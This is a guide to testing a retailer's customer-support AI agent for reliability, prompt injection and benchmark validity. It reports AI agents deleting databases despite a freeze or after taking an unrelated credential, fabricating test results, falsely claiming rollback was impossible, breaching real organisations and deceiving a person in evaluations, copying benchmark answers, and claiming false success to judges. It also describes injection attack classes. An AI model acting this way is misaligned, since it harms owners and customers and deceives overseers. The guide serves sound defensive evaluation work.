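Waiting for the payment system to fail during a test is slow, so the evaluator makes it fail on purpose. The robustness scores described earlier measure how much such faults reduce accuracy. Here the evaluator wants to know which failure mode each fault causes.

Pan and colleagues mention crashes, omissions and wrong values as faults to inject. At the retailer, the payment tool could return an error, and the look-up could return nothing or give the kettle's price as $640. A delayed answer is a fourth kind of fault. Testing each of the four faults ten times on each of three tools takes 120 runs. The evaluator should write down the acceptable responses before the runs, since almost any behaviour can seem reasonable afterwards.

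A "not found" result is a good test because agents fail it in opposite ways. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that give up after one failed search, while *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* describes agents that substitute something similar. The support agent should instead ask the customer to confirm the order number. Wrong values are harder for the agent to detect because they come without an error message. The evaluator may find that only the $200 limit prevents a $640 refund.

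An agent that retries a refund after a timeout may pay the customer twice. Payment systems often prevent this with an idempotency key, a code attached to each request so that the system can recognise a repeat. Conventional software retries with an identical request, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes the request again, and the second version may differ. If the scaffold computes the key from the whole request, "cracked kettle, $64" and "broken kettle, $64" get different keys, and the customer gets $128. A key made from the order number and the item would match both times. To test for double payment, the evaluator lets the payment go through, withholds the confirmation and counts the refunds in the payment records.

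### Testing stopping and rollback

An agent should stop when it has finished the task or can't finish it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists carrying on after the task is complete as a separate failure mode. The evaluator can make the look-up tool fail permanently and see whether the agent passes the case to an employee or keeps trying. Whatever the test shows, the scaffold should enforce a limit on tool calls. The kettle case takes three, so a limit of 20 leaves plenty of room. Without a limit, if 100 of the 10,000 monthly cases ran to 1,000 calls each, they would make 100,000 calls a month, compared with about 30,000 for all the others.

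The evaluator should also interrupt runs between steps. If staff stop the agent after it pays a refund but before it writes to the customer, somebody has to find the half-finished case and complete it. Repeating the interruption after each step shows which half-finished cases the retailer's staff can recognise.

Rolling back an agent means restoring its memory and plan to an earlier state and, separately, undoing its actions, because restoring the agent doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They also cite research in which restored agents issued payments a second time.

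To test this, the evaluator saves the agent's state just before a refund, lets the refund go through, then restores the saved state and restarts the agent. The payment records should show only one refund. The evaluator also has staff restore a backup of the order database, times the restore, and checks that the agent's credential can't delete the backups.

### The failure that 300 runs will miss

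The retailer's analysis now contains two failures that look very different in testing. Suppose the agent pays a wrong refund in 2% of its 10,000 monthly cases, at an average cost of $15. Those 200 refunds cost $3,000 a month. Suppose it also deletes all open orders once in every 20,000 cases, at a cost of $50,000. This happens once every two months on average, so it costs an average of $25,000 a month, more than eight times as much as the wrong refunds.

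In 300 test runs, the evaluator would expect about six wrong refunds. The chance of seeing at least one deletion is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^300, or 1.5%. The evaluator would need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, which is as many cases as the retailer handles in six months. Early experience with the deployed agent wouldn't help much either, since about 60% of months would pass without a deletion.

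The evaluator also cannot know that the rate is one in 20,000. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%, which here would mean losing $5 million each month. Pan and colleagues warn that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Testing at this scale leaves the probability of a catastrophic failure almost unknown.

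Fault injection can help if the evaluator guesses the trigger. Suppose duplicates turn up in one case in 200, and the agent deletes the orders in one in 100 of those cases and never otherwise. The overall failure rate is the same one in 20,000. But if the evaluator puts a duplicate in every test case, they have a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once in 300 runs. However, nobody can think of every trigger before testing.

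Removing the delete function works even if nobody has guessed the failure or estimated its rate. An employee then has to clear about 50 duplicates a month by hand. Testing will seldom reveal rare, severe failures, so security teams have to rely mostly on permission limits like this one to guard against them.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the development platform Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive apologised.

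According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, the agent also reportedly produced fake data, fabricated test results, and wrongly claimed that rollback was impossible. Someone who believed that claim might have given up on data that was still recoverable. Staff should test whether they can recover data by restoring a database, and never rely on the agent that deleted the data for the answer.

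Much of the public account comes from Lemkin's own posts, and the exact count of lost records came from the agent. The agent's explanations of why it acted deserve little weight, since a model produces a confession the same way it produces any other text. Even without those explanations, we can conclude that the freeze was an instruction and that the agent could still change the database during the freeze.

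A similar case followed on 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, said a coding agent had deleted his production database and its backups with one call to his hosting provider. In Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, Crane says the agent hit a credential error during a routine task, searched for another token and found one in an unrelated file. He had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports him saying that customers lost reservations. If this account, again the owner's, is right, an employee watching the screen would have had nine seconds to intervene, but a token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion.

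### Isolating the test environment

Testing how an agent fails can cause real failures if the test environment connects to live systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. Pan and colleagues cite this disclosure, others from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and a report from Meta's AI researchers when discussing tests with exposed network paths, real targets or excessive permissions. They treat such incidents as reliability failures because the test itself went outside its specified conditions.

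According to TechTarget's *AI agent security*, the institute found unsanctioned activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs in July. Of the 19 instances, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to deceive a real person. The institute found no resulting harm. Misconfigured task prompts led some agents to believe wrongly that they couldn't finish the task within its limits, but other agents exceeded the limits even with correct instructions.

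These were cybersecurity tasks, run without the usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about a customer support agent. The retailer is more likely to have a simpler accident, in which someone copies 200 real complaints into the test system, forgets that the email tool is live, and 200 customers receive test replies. In both cases, the people running the test assumed it was separated from real systems, but nobody had checked. Before it starts, the evaluation team therefore needs to know how to isolate a test environment, which experience with language models doesn't teach.

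The retailer's test environment should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list, and it should contain no live credentials. A fake mail server can record emails without delivering them, and a test payment account can accept refunds without moving money. Before the first run, the evaluator checks that the agent's machine can't reach a public website or the live payment system but can reach the test payment account. During the tests, an alarm on blocked connections shows whether the agent is trying to reach anything that isn't on the list.

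The evaluator should also have a person complete each test case with the agent's tools, to confirm that the task is possible. This removes one known cause of the institute's incidents. The network block is still necessary because, as Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told TechTarget, "instruction is not containment."

### Demonstrating the findings

For any failed run, the evaluator should be able to show a colleague where the error entered, what evidence available to the agent contradicted it, and which control would have stopped it. For every catastrophic entry in the failure analysis, the evaluator should be able to attempt the action with the agent's own credential and show that the receiving system refuses it. An estimate that the failure is rare can replace this test only if the evaluator can produce the tens of thousands of runs that support it.

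The payment records should show only one refund after a timeout and after a restored state. The evaluator should also know when staff last restored the order database from a backup and how long it took. The evidence for the tests themselves is a log of blocked connections, including the deliberate attempts made before the first run.

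## Testing the agent against prompt injection

An attacker can deliberately cause some of the failures that otherwise happen by accident. He can email the agent hidden instructions and try again when they fail. The retailer can test how well the agent resists by having people attack it first, which security teams call red-teaming. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. This rate is easy to misread because it depends on who attacked, what they were trying to achieve and how many tries they had.

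### Building a test scenario

A prompt injection test needs a legitimate task, instructions for a harmful action hidden in something the agent reads during that task, and a check of whether the agent took that action. At the retailer, the task could be handling the emailed complaint about a cracked kettle. Hidden instructions in the email tell the agent to send out the address of customer 7, one of the invented marker customers. After the run, software searches the outgoing emails for customer 7's markers.

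The evaluator should hide instructions only where an outsider could write them. For the support agent, those places are the email, an attachment, a delivery note and the parcel company's tracking result. The attacker's goals come from the list of the worst things the agent could do: paying an undeserved refund, disclosing another customer's data, writing to a stranger, saving a false note in memory or promising a replacement. Pairing each of the four places with each of the five goals gives 20 scenarios.

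An agent can appear safe because the test is broken. The evaluator should first carry out the harmful action by hand with the agent's tools, to confirm that the action is possible and that the test detects it. If an access control blocks the action, such as a limit on reading other customers' orders, the test measures that control rather than the model. The evaluator can record that result, then turn the control off in the test copy to see what the model does without it. When an attack fails, the evaluator should check the trace to confirm that the hidden text reached the model, because the agent may never have opened the attachment containing it.

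The evaluator also has to score the legitimate task, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports both scores for 11 models. Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the attacker's goal in only 4.6% of attacked runs on one test, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks when nobody attacked it. On a second test, Inkling 1T completed 84% of ordinary tasks without attacks and 51% with them. At the retailer, failures like these would leave real complaints unresolved even when the attack failed.

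### Attacks written for one model

The choice of attacks can decide the result of a test, as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed in experiments first published in January 2025. (CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent built on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich researchers that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. They first had to fix several bugs in its scenarios.

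The new model resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then held a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. The testers developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so the result didn't depend on tailoring an attack to one task. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the target system.

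The model is now two years old, so neither percentage is a good guide to how a current product would perform. The gap between them still matters, because a security team that had run only the known attacks would have reported 11% and underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of seven. Attackers who adapt have also beaten defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero, according to research cited in the competition paper discussed below.

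### Averages and dangerous goals

CAISI also measured the success rate for each of five attack goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious program, to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between goals. Running the malicious program was both easy to induce and very harmful. Stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it because one success would do so much damage.

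At the retailer, an average could hide this problem completely. Suppose the evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of three goals, before and after a change to the agent's instructions:

| Attacker's goal | Successes before | Successes after | Harm from one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a $5 voucher to the reply | 40 | 4 | $5 |
| Refund an undamaged item | 8 | 8 | Up to $200 |
| Disclose another customer's address | 2 | 2 | Nobody can undo it |
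| Average success rate | 17% | 5% | |

The average has fallen by almost three-quarters, but the agent is just as likely as before to make the two serious mistakes. The evaluator should therefore report each goal separately, with the harm it would cause, and set a pass mark for each.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public contest that tested many more models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't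 reliably harder to attack.

An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. This definition makes sense for an assistant whose user reads its final answer, but it leaves out many harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those attempts counted as successes. The retailer should count every harmful action, because it loses the same $200 whether or not the agent mentions the refund.

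In other ways the contest was easier for attackers than real life. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound, but only for attacks that get a single turn. That bound doesn't cover the support agent, because an attacker can read its reply and write back.

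Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models performed best. Its involvement probably didn't decide the ranking, since participants saw the models under random names and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern. One family of nearly identical attacks, which present the task as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

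Attacks collected from a weak model are therefore poor evidence about a strong one. Gray Swan publicly released 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen but not against any of the closed models, which their developers don't offer for download. A retailer whose agent runs on one of those closed models could try all 95, see nearly all of them fail, and learn almost nothing about how secure the agent is. Gray Swan offers tests with the full set on request.

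The contest has continued, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Newer models do much better on a Gray Swan benchmark whose results Anthropic published in July. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was reporting on its own product and its competitors', but the tenfold difference within 15 attempts is large enough to matter when choosing a model.

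### Two hundred attempts

Even if each email has only a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 200 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200), assuming the attempts are independent.

In CAISI's experiments, repeated attempts at an attack were far from independent. The staff tried each of the five goals 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. The likely reason is that some goals were harder to achieve than others. For example, if attacks succeeded 71% of the time on four goals and never on the fifth, the average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. Repeating an attack helps a lot, but only on goals where the agent is vulnerable.

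Other tests show the same shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for that model with strong attacks, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. The last column shows what independent attempts would have produced:

| Model tested | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
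|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overstates the danger in every row, but a particular agent may be at greater risk than the formula suggests. In the Gray Swan contest, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, the success rate in those 13 would have been about 1.4%, which gives a 94% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. Nobody succeeded in the other 24. The calculated 63% describes neither group, and a retailer can't tell from the average which group its agent belongs to.

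It is better to measure the effect of repeated attempts than to calculate it. The retailer could try each of its 20 scenarios 25 times, for a total of 500 attempts, and report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose 10 of the 500 attempts (2%) succeed. If all 10 are in the attachment scenarios, the retailer can stop the agent from opening attachments. If they are in 10 different scenarios, half the scenarios are vulnerable and no single fix will block all the attacks.

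The two figures can differ widely. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts in each scenario against Reflection's Beam model. Few individual hidden-instruction attacks worked, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

### Fixed attacks, staff and outside testers

The cheapest approach is a fixed set of attacks, which software can run overnight and repeat exactly, so it is good for comparing two models or checking whether a new instruction helps. Reflection used one fixed message, which posed as the user, to test a short policy telling agents to ignore instructions in tool results. With the policy, Inkling 1T's attack success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection says this doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan co-founder Zou goes further,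 saying that fixed tests give a false sense of security. His company sells an alternative to fixed tests, but the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests supports him.

The retailer's own staff can adapt attacks to the agent because they know which refund rules have exceptions and which fields customers can fill in, and they can read the traces to see how close each attack came to succeeding. In a reasonable exercise, two people would spend three days developing attacks on ten of the 20 scenarios, then measure the best ones on the other ten, as CAISI did. They can start from known classes of attack, such as text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, false system messages, claims that new rules have replaced the old ones, and promises or threats. They should concentrate on attacks against tool-using agents, because Dziemian and colleagues found that the methods that worked best on them mostly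 differed from those that worked best on coding agents.

But staff who rarely attack language models may fail to break the agent because they lack skill, and the retailer could then wrongly conclude that the agent is secure. In the Gray Swan contest, a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Four people each wrote all the attacks in one of the four largest or most widely applicable families. Outside testers are therefore worth paying for when a successful attack would be expensive or irreversible. They cost more than staff, need time to learn the system, and should work only in the isolated test copy with invented customers.

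Software can now do some of this adaptive work. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, watch the response and try again. In a trial on a copy of the Gray Swan arena, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). Human red-teamers succeeded in 13% (The Decoder, *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*). GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, where it cut prices and cancelled another customer's order. These are OpenAI's own results, and the company doesn't let anyone else use GPT-Red, but they suggest that human testers alone can miss most of the weaknesses an automated attacker would find.

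The retailer should run fixed attacks first, correct the faults they expose, and then have staff attack the improved agent. Outside testers should come last, so that the retailer doesn't pay them to find faults a free test could have found. They should test the agent before it gets permission to pay refunds on its own.

### What a low rate permits

A lower attack success rate is a good reason to prefer one model over another if both faced the same attacks in the same scaffold, but the rate doesn't transfer well to other conditions. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the contest, 2.5% against the attacks collected from that contest, and 4.7% in the benchmark with strong attacks. In Anthropic's own browser tests, the rate was 8.0% without extra safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones.

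Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna was the hardest to attack in that test but the easiest in the Gray Swan figures that Schneier quotes, where the success rates within 15 attempts were 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. The two tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts, so both may be right. A buyer who assumed that the ranking from one test applied to the other setting would have been wrong.

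An attack success rate of zero has similar limits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted all 949 attacks in one of Reflection's tests. By the rule of three, the true rate for that kind of attack in that setting is probably below about 0.3%. But every attack used the same template, so the result is almost no evidence of how the model would handle a different one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 also had a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Some attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark still worked on it, though.

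The probability of a breach depends on how many people attack and what they can gain, as well as on the success rate. Suppose the retailer restricts each case to one customer and allows one refund per item. An attacker who sends 200 emails about a single $200 purchase, with a 63% chance of success, gains $126 on average, which the retailer can absorb. Without the restriction to one customer, the attacker would have the same 63% chance of obtaining other customers' addresses, and the retailer could not undo the disclosure.

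A low attack success rate therefore can't replace the limits on payments and data. Willison (2026) thinks recent training against injection makes attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. To him, 6,000 failed attempts by the public don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The more the retailer can reverse or cap the harm its agent could do, the less it has to rely on the attack success rate.

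### Showing that the test was hard enough

For each scenario, the evaluator should be able to show the legitimate task, where an outsider could insert text, the harmful goal, and the record that proves whether the harmful action happened. If the attack failed, the trace should show whether the model ignored the hidden text or an enforced limit stopped the action.

The evaluator should report each attack success rate with the date, the model version, the safeguards in use, the number of attempts per scenario and a description of who wrote the attacks. The results should be listed separately for each goal, and the report should name every scenario in which even one attempt succeeded. To check whether the attackers were competent, the evaluator can run the best attacks on a second model that published tests have found more vulnerable to prompt injection. If the attacks fail there too, a low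 success rate against the agent probably reflects the attackers' lack of skill.

The evaluator should assume that an attack will eventually succeed for every attacker's goal that would cause irreversible harm. For each of these goals, the evaluator should repeat the direct call from the permission tests, as if the model had obeyed the attacker. If the order system releases another customer's address, the agent isn't ready, regardless of its attack success rate.

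## Why no standard benchmark settles the question

A vendor might answer a request for all these tests with a single number, such as 92% on a public customer service benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so it lets a buyer compare many products easily. The retailer still can't approve its agent based on that score, because the benchmark may contain faulty tasks, the vendor may have used a different scaffold from the retailer's, and the agent may have found the answers without doing the work.

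### Four meanings of "repeatable"

When a vendor calls a score repeatable, the word can mean four different things:

| Meaning | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same result on a rerun | The vendor runs the same agent on the same tasks again | Whether anyone else would get that result |
| The same result in another laboratory | Outsiders repeat the test from the vendor's written description | Whether the result depends on the vendor's scaffold |
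| The same result under another scaffold | A tester puts the same model into different software | Whether the tasks resemble the buyer's |
| Validity for the buyer's own deployment | The retailer tests its own agent on its own kinds of cases | Whether the result will last when customers or software change |

Even rerunning a benchmark with nothing changed can give different results, as the reliability tests showed. But even if an agent scored 92% on an airline benchmark across all reruns, laboratories and scaffolds, it could still misapply the retailer's rule on opened goods.

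Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which uses one open-source program to evaluate agents on nine benchmarks, including one for customer service. This makes scores from different laboratories easier to compare, but none of the benchmarks contains the retailer's refund policy or order database.

Buyers will find it hardest to establish that a benchmark's results are valid for their own deployment. Rabanser and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Both systems had been judged capable in internal assessments.

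### Faulty tasks

The Princeton study left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because of errors in them. One possible error is an answer key that marks the right action as wrong. If half of those 24 tasks had that error, an agent that always took the right action would score 38 out of 50, or 76%. An agent could score higher only by taking wrong actions that the answer key marks as right.

OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, just over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could fail roughly one in six problems across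 the whole benchmark.

OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it had some interest in the audit's outcome. The audit could also have missed the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions, because these would mostly affect problems that models seem to solve.

A vendor's score needs to come with a date and the benchmark version. Benchmarks go out of use. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, two successors to τ-bench, as legacy evaluations on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

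### The same model under two scaffolds

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the foundation's standard scaffold. The same model scored 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

Both scores are valid. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models from different companies because the standard scaffold favours no provider. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's features might reasonably care more about 99.9%. The retailer can't tell from either score how well its own agent would perform, because that agent would use neither scaffold and would handle customer support rather than puzzles.

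The evaluator should ask the vendor which scaffold produced the benchmark score and whether the product uses the same one. If the vendor allowed 100 tool calls per task in the benchmark and the product stops after 20, the benchmark tested a different agent from the one the security team is evaluating.

### Agents that look up the answers

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. NIST's evaluation center, CAISI, searched the traces of its past tests and found agents using their tools to cheat.

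In one test, Cybench, agents solve security challenges by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. NIST reports that some agents found the flags, or complete walkthroughs, on the internet. In SWE-bench Verified, agents had to fix bugs that developers had long since fixed. CAISI had given agents internet access so that they could install the software they needed, but this also let them download a newer version of the code and copy the fix.

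CAISI had too many traces for its staff to read, so it had language models score each one against a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, as NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes. NIST warns that spot checks by people may miss rare cheating. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 random traces has only about a 40% chance of seeing it. NIST also recommends closing the loopholes and putting clear rules in the task instructions, which makes comparisons between models fairer.

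How the evaluator counts cheating can change an agent's score considerably. Suppose an agent solves 150 of 200 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 85% if cheating counts as success, 75% if it counts as failure and 83% if the evaluator drops those tasks. Cheating also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Because of cheating, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 instead of one, and it didn't consider the figures robust.

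The retailer could easily create the same loophole. If it builds test cases from last year's complaints, the order records may still show the refund that an employee paid. The agent would look up the order, find "$64 refunded" and copy the amount. To prevent this, the evaluator has to restore the records before each run to their state on the day the customer complained.

### Models that have seen the test

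Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. An OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. A model that remembers a fix gets credit for solving the problem, but remembering that fix won't help it with a new bug.

Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, an executive of the data company Scale AI says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on similar new ones. His company sells private tests, but the SWE-bench audit supports his point.

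NIST started its own evaluation program in July. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST runs models on data that their developers never see, and organisations can submit their own data and tasks to learn how leading models perform on them. The program is of limited use to the retailer because it began with models that interpret images, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It also tests models, not a retailer's agent with its tools and payment limits. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that NIST cautions against reading too much into the early results.

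### Judges that make mistakes

Software can check whether the payment system paid $64, but it can't easily check whether an apology answers the customer's question. Evaluators often use another language model to judge that, but an agent's confident closing message can mislead the judge, as it did in Advani's study.

A weak judge can also change the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A handles 90% of cases correctly and reports its failures, while agent B handles 85% correctly and claims success every time. If the judge marks every correct case and every admitted failure accurately but accepts half of B's false claims, A scores 90% and B scores 92.5%, so the retailer would buy the worse agent.

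A vendor that quotes a score from an automated judge should be able to say how often people agreed with the judge's verdicts. If the vendor can't, the evaluator should give more weight to results that software checked against a database.

### What public benchmarks are good for

Public scores can still help narrow the field with little effort. Suppose the retailer is considering five models and plans 360 test runs for each. If two of the models score 40% on a public customer service test and the others score above 80%, it can drop those two and avoid 720 of the 1,800 runs. But it should first confirm that all five were tested with the same scaffold, since changing the scaffold alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

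A small difference in benchmark scores is not a good reason to choose one model over another. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a model that scores 83% may be just as good.

Public tests can also expose gross weaknesses, such as a model that often calls the wrong tool or obeys almost any hidden instruction. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but describes them as useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. ExecutiveGov's account of the same guidance says they suit structured, stable tasks with answers that software can verify. Calculating a refund fits that description fairly well, but answering an angry email about two orders doesn't.

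A small shop with nobody to build a private test set could reasonably choose a model by its public scores if the agent only drafts replies and an employee sends them. But those scores are not strong enough evidence to approve an agent that pays out money on its own.

### Building a private test set

Little official guidance exists for this task. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, published a guide to good practice, but it does not cover how to build one's own evaluations. It also excludes tests of agents, because scaffolds and test environments raise additional problems. Pan and colleagues point to a more useful NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, which divides the work into setting objectives, building tests for the particular context, taking the measurements and questioning the evidence.

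The retailer's best source of test cases is its own email. The evaluator should draw them at random from a full year, so that they include the weeks before Christmas, rather than ask staff for memorable examples. The evaluator then replaces names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones in both the emails and the order records, but keeps the spelling mistakes and missing details.

A purely random sample would contain too few of the unusual cases. If 1% of emails are unclear or contradictory, 200 random cases would include about two of them. It is better to take a set number from each group and correct for this afterwards. The shares and results in this example are invented:

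| Kind of case | Share of real cases | Test cases | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or lost parcel | 35% | 40 | 38 |
| Damaged or faulty item | 30% | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong or missing item | 15% | 30 | 27 |
| Question that needs no refund | 14% | 30 | 30 |
| Refund that the policy forbids | 5% | 30 | 21 |
| Unclear or contradictory email | 1% | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 169 |

The raw success rate is 169 out of 200, or 84.5%, but it gives too much weight to the rare cases. To estimate the rate for real mail, the evaluator multiplies each group's success rate by its share of real cases and adds the results. The estimate is about 93%, plus or minus nearly four percentage points.

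The group results are more useful than either total. The agent mishandled 30% of the requests that the policy forbids. The retailer gets about 500 such requests a month, so each month it could pay 150 refunds it doesn't owe, worth up to $30,000. A public benchmark with a different policy would not have shown this.

For each case, the evaluator writes down what the records should show afterwards. For the cracked kettle, they should show exactly one refund of $64 to the original card, one email to the customer's address, and no other changed record. An employee's decision last year isn't always right, so two experienced employees should apply the policy separately. If they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and guessing shouldn't count against the agent.

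Exact matching can be too strict when a task has more than one correct outcome. Lassiter and Bent describe MultiCAT-Bench, a test that accepts a response only if every tool and value matches the expected answer, or if the agent correctly calls no tool. That works for checking a refund amount. But if a policy lets a customer have either a refund or a new kettle, the evaluator should list both outcomes as correct.

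The people who improve the agent's instructions need some cases to practise on, but their repeated attempts gradually fit the instructions to those cases, so other cases have to be held back for the final test. Suppose they try 20 versions on 120 cases, and each version's true accuracy is 90%. If the scores were independent, the best version would score about 95% by luck. The effect would be smaller in practice because all the versions face the same cases, but the winning score would still be too high.

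The retailer could therefore write 320 cases, give 120 to the people working on the agent and hold back the 200 in the table. Someone outside that group would keep those 200 and run them only when the agent is ready for a decision. If the agent fails and its developers study the traces, the cases become practice material and the retailer needs new ones. The evaluator should also confirm that the model provider's contract rules out training on the test emails.

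**Checking the judge.** Suppose a language model judges the 200 replies to customers and passes 180 of them. Two employees then regrade all 20 failures and 40 random passes without seeing the model's verdicts. They find that five of the failures were good replies and four of the 40 passes (10%) were bad ones. The best estimate is then 180 × 0.9 + 5 = 167 good replies, or about 83.5% of the 200, compared with the judge's 90%.

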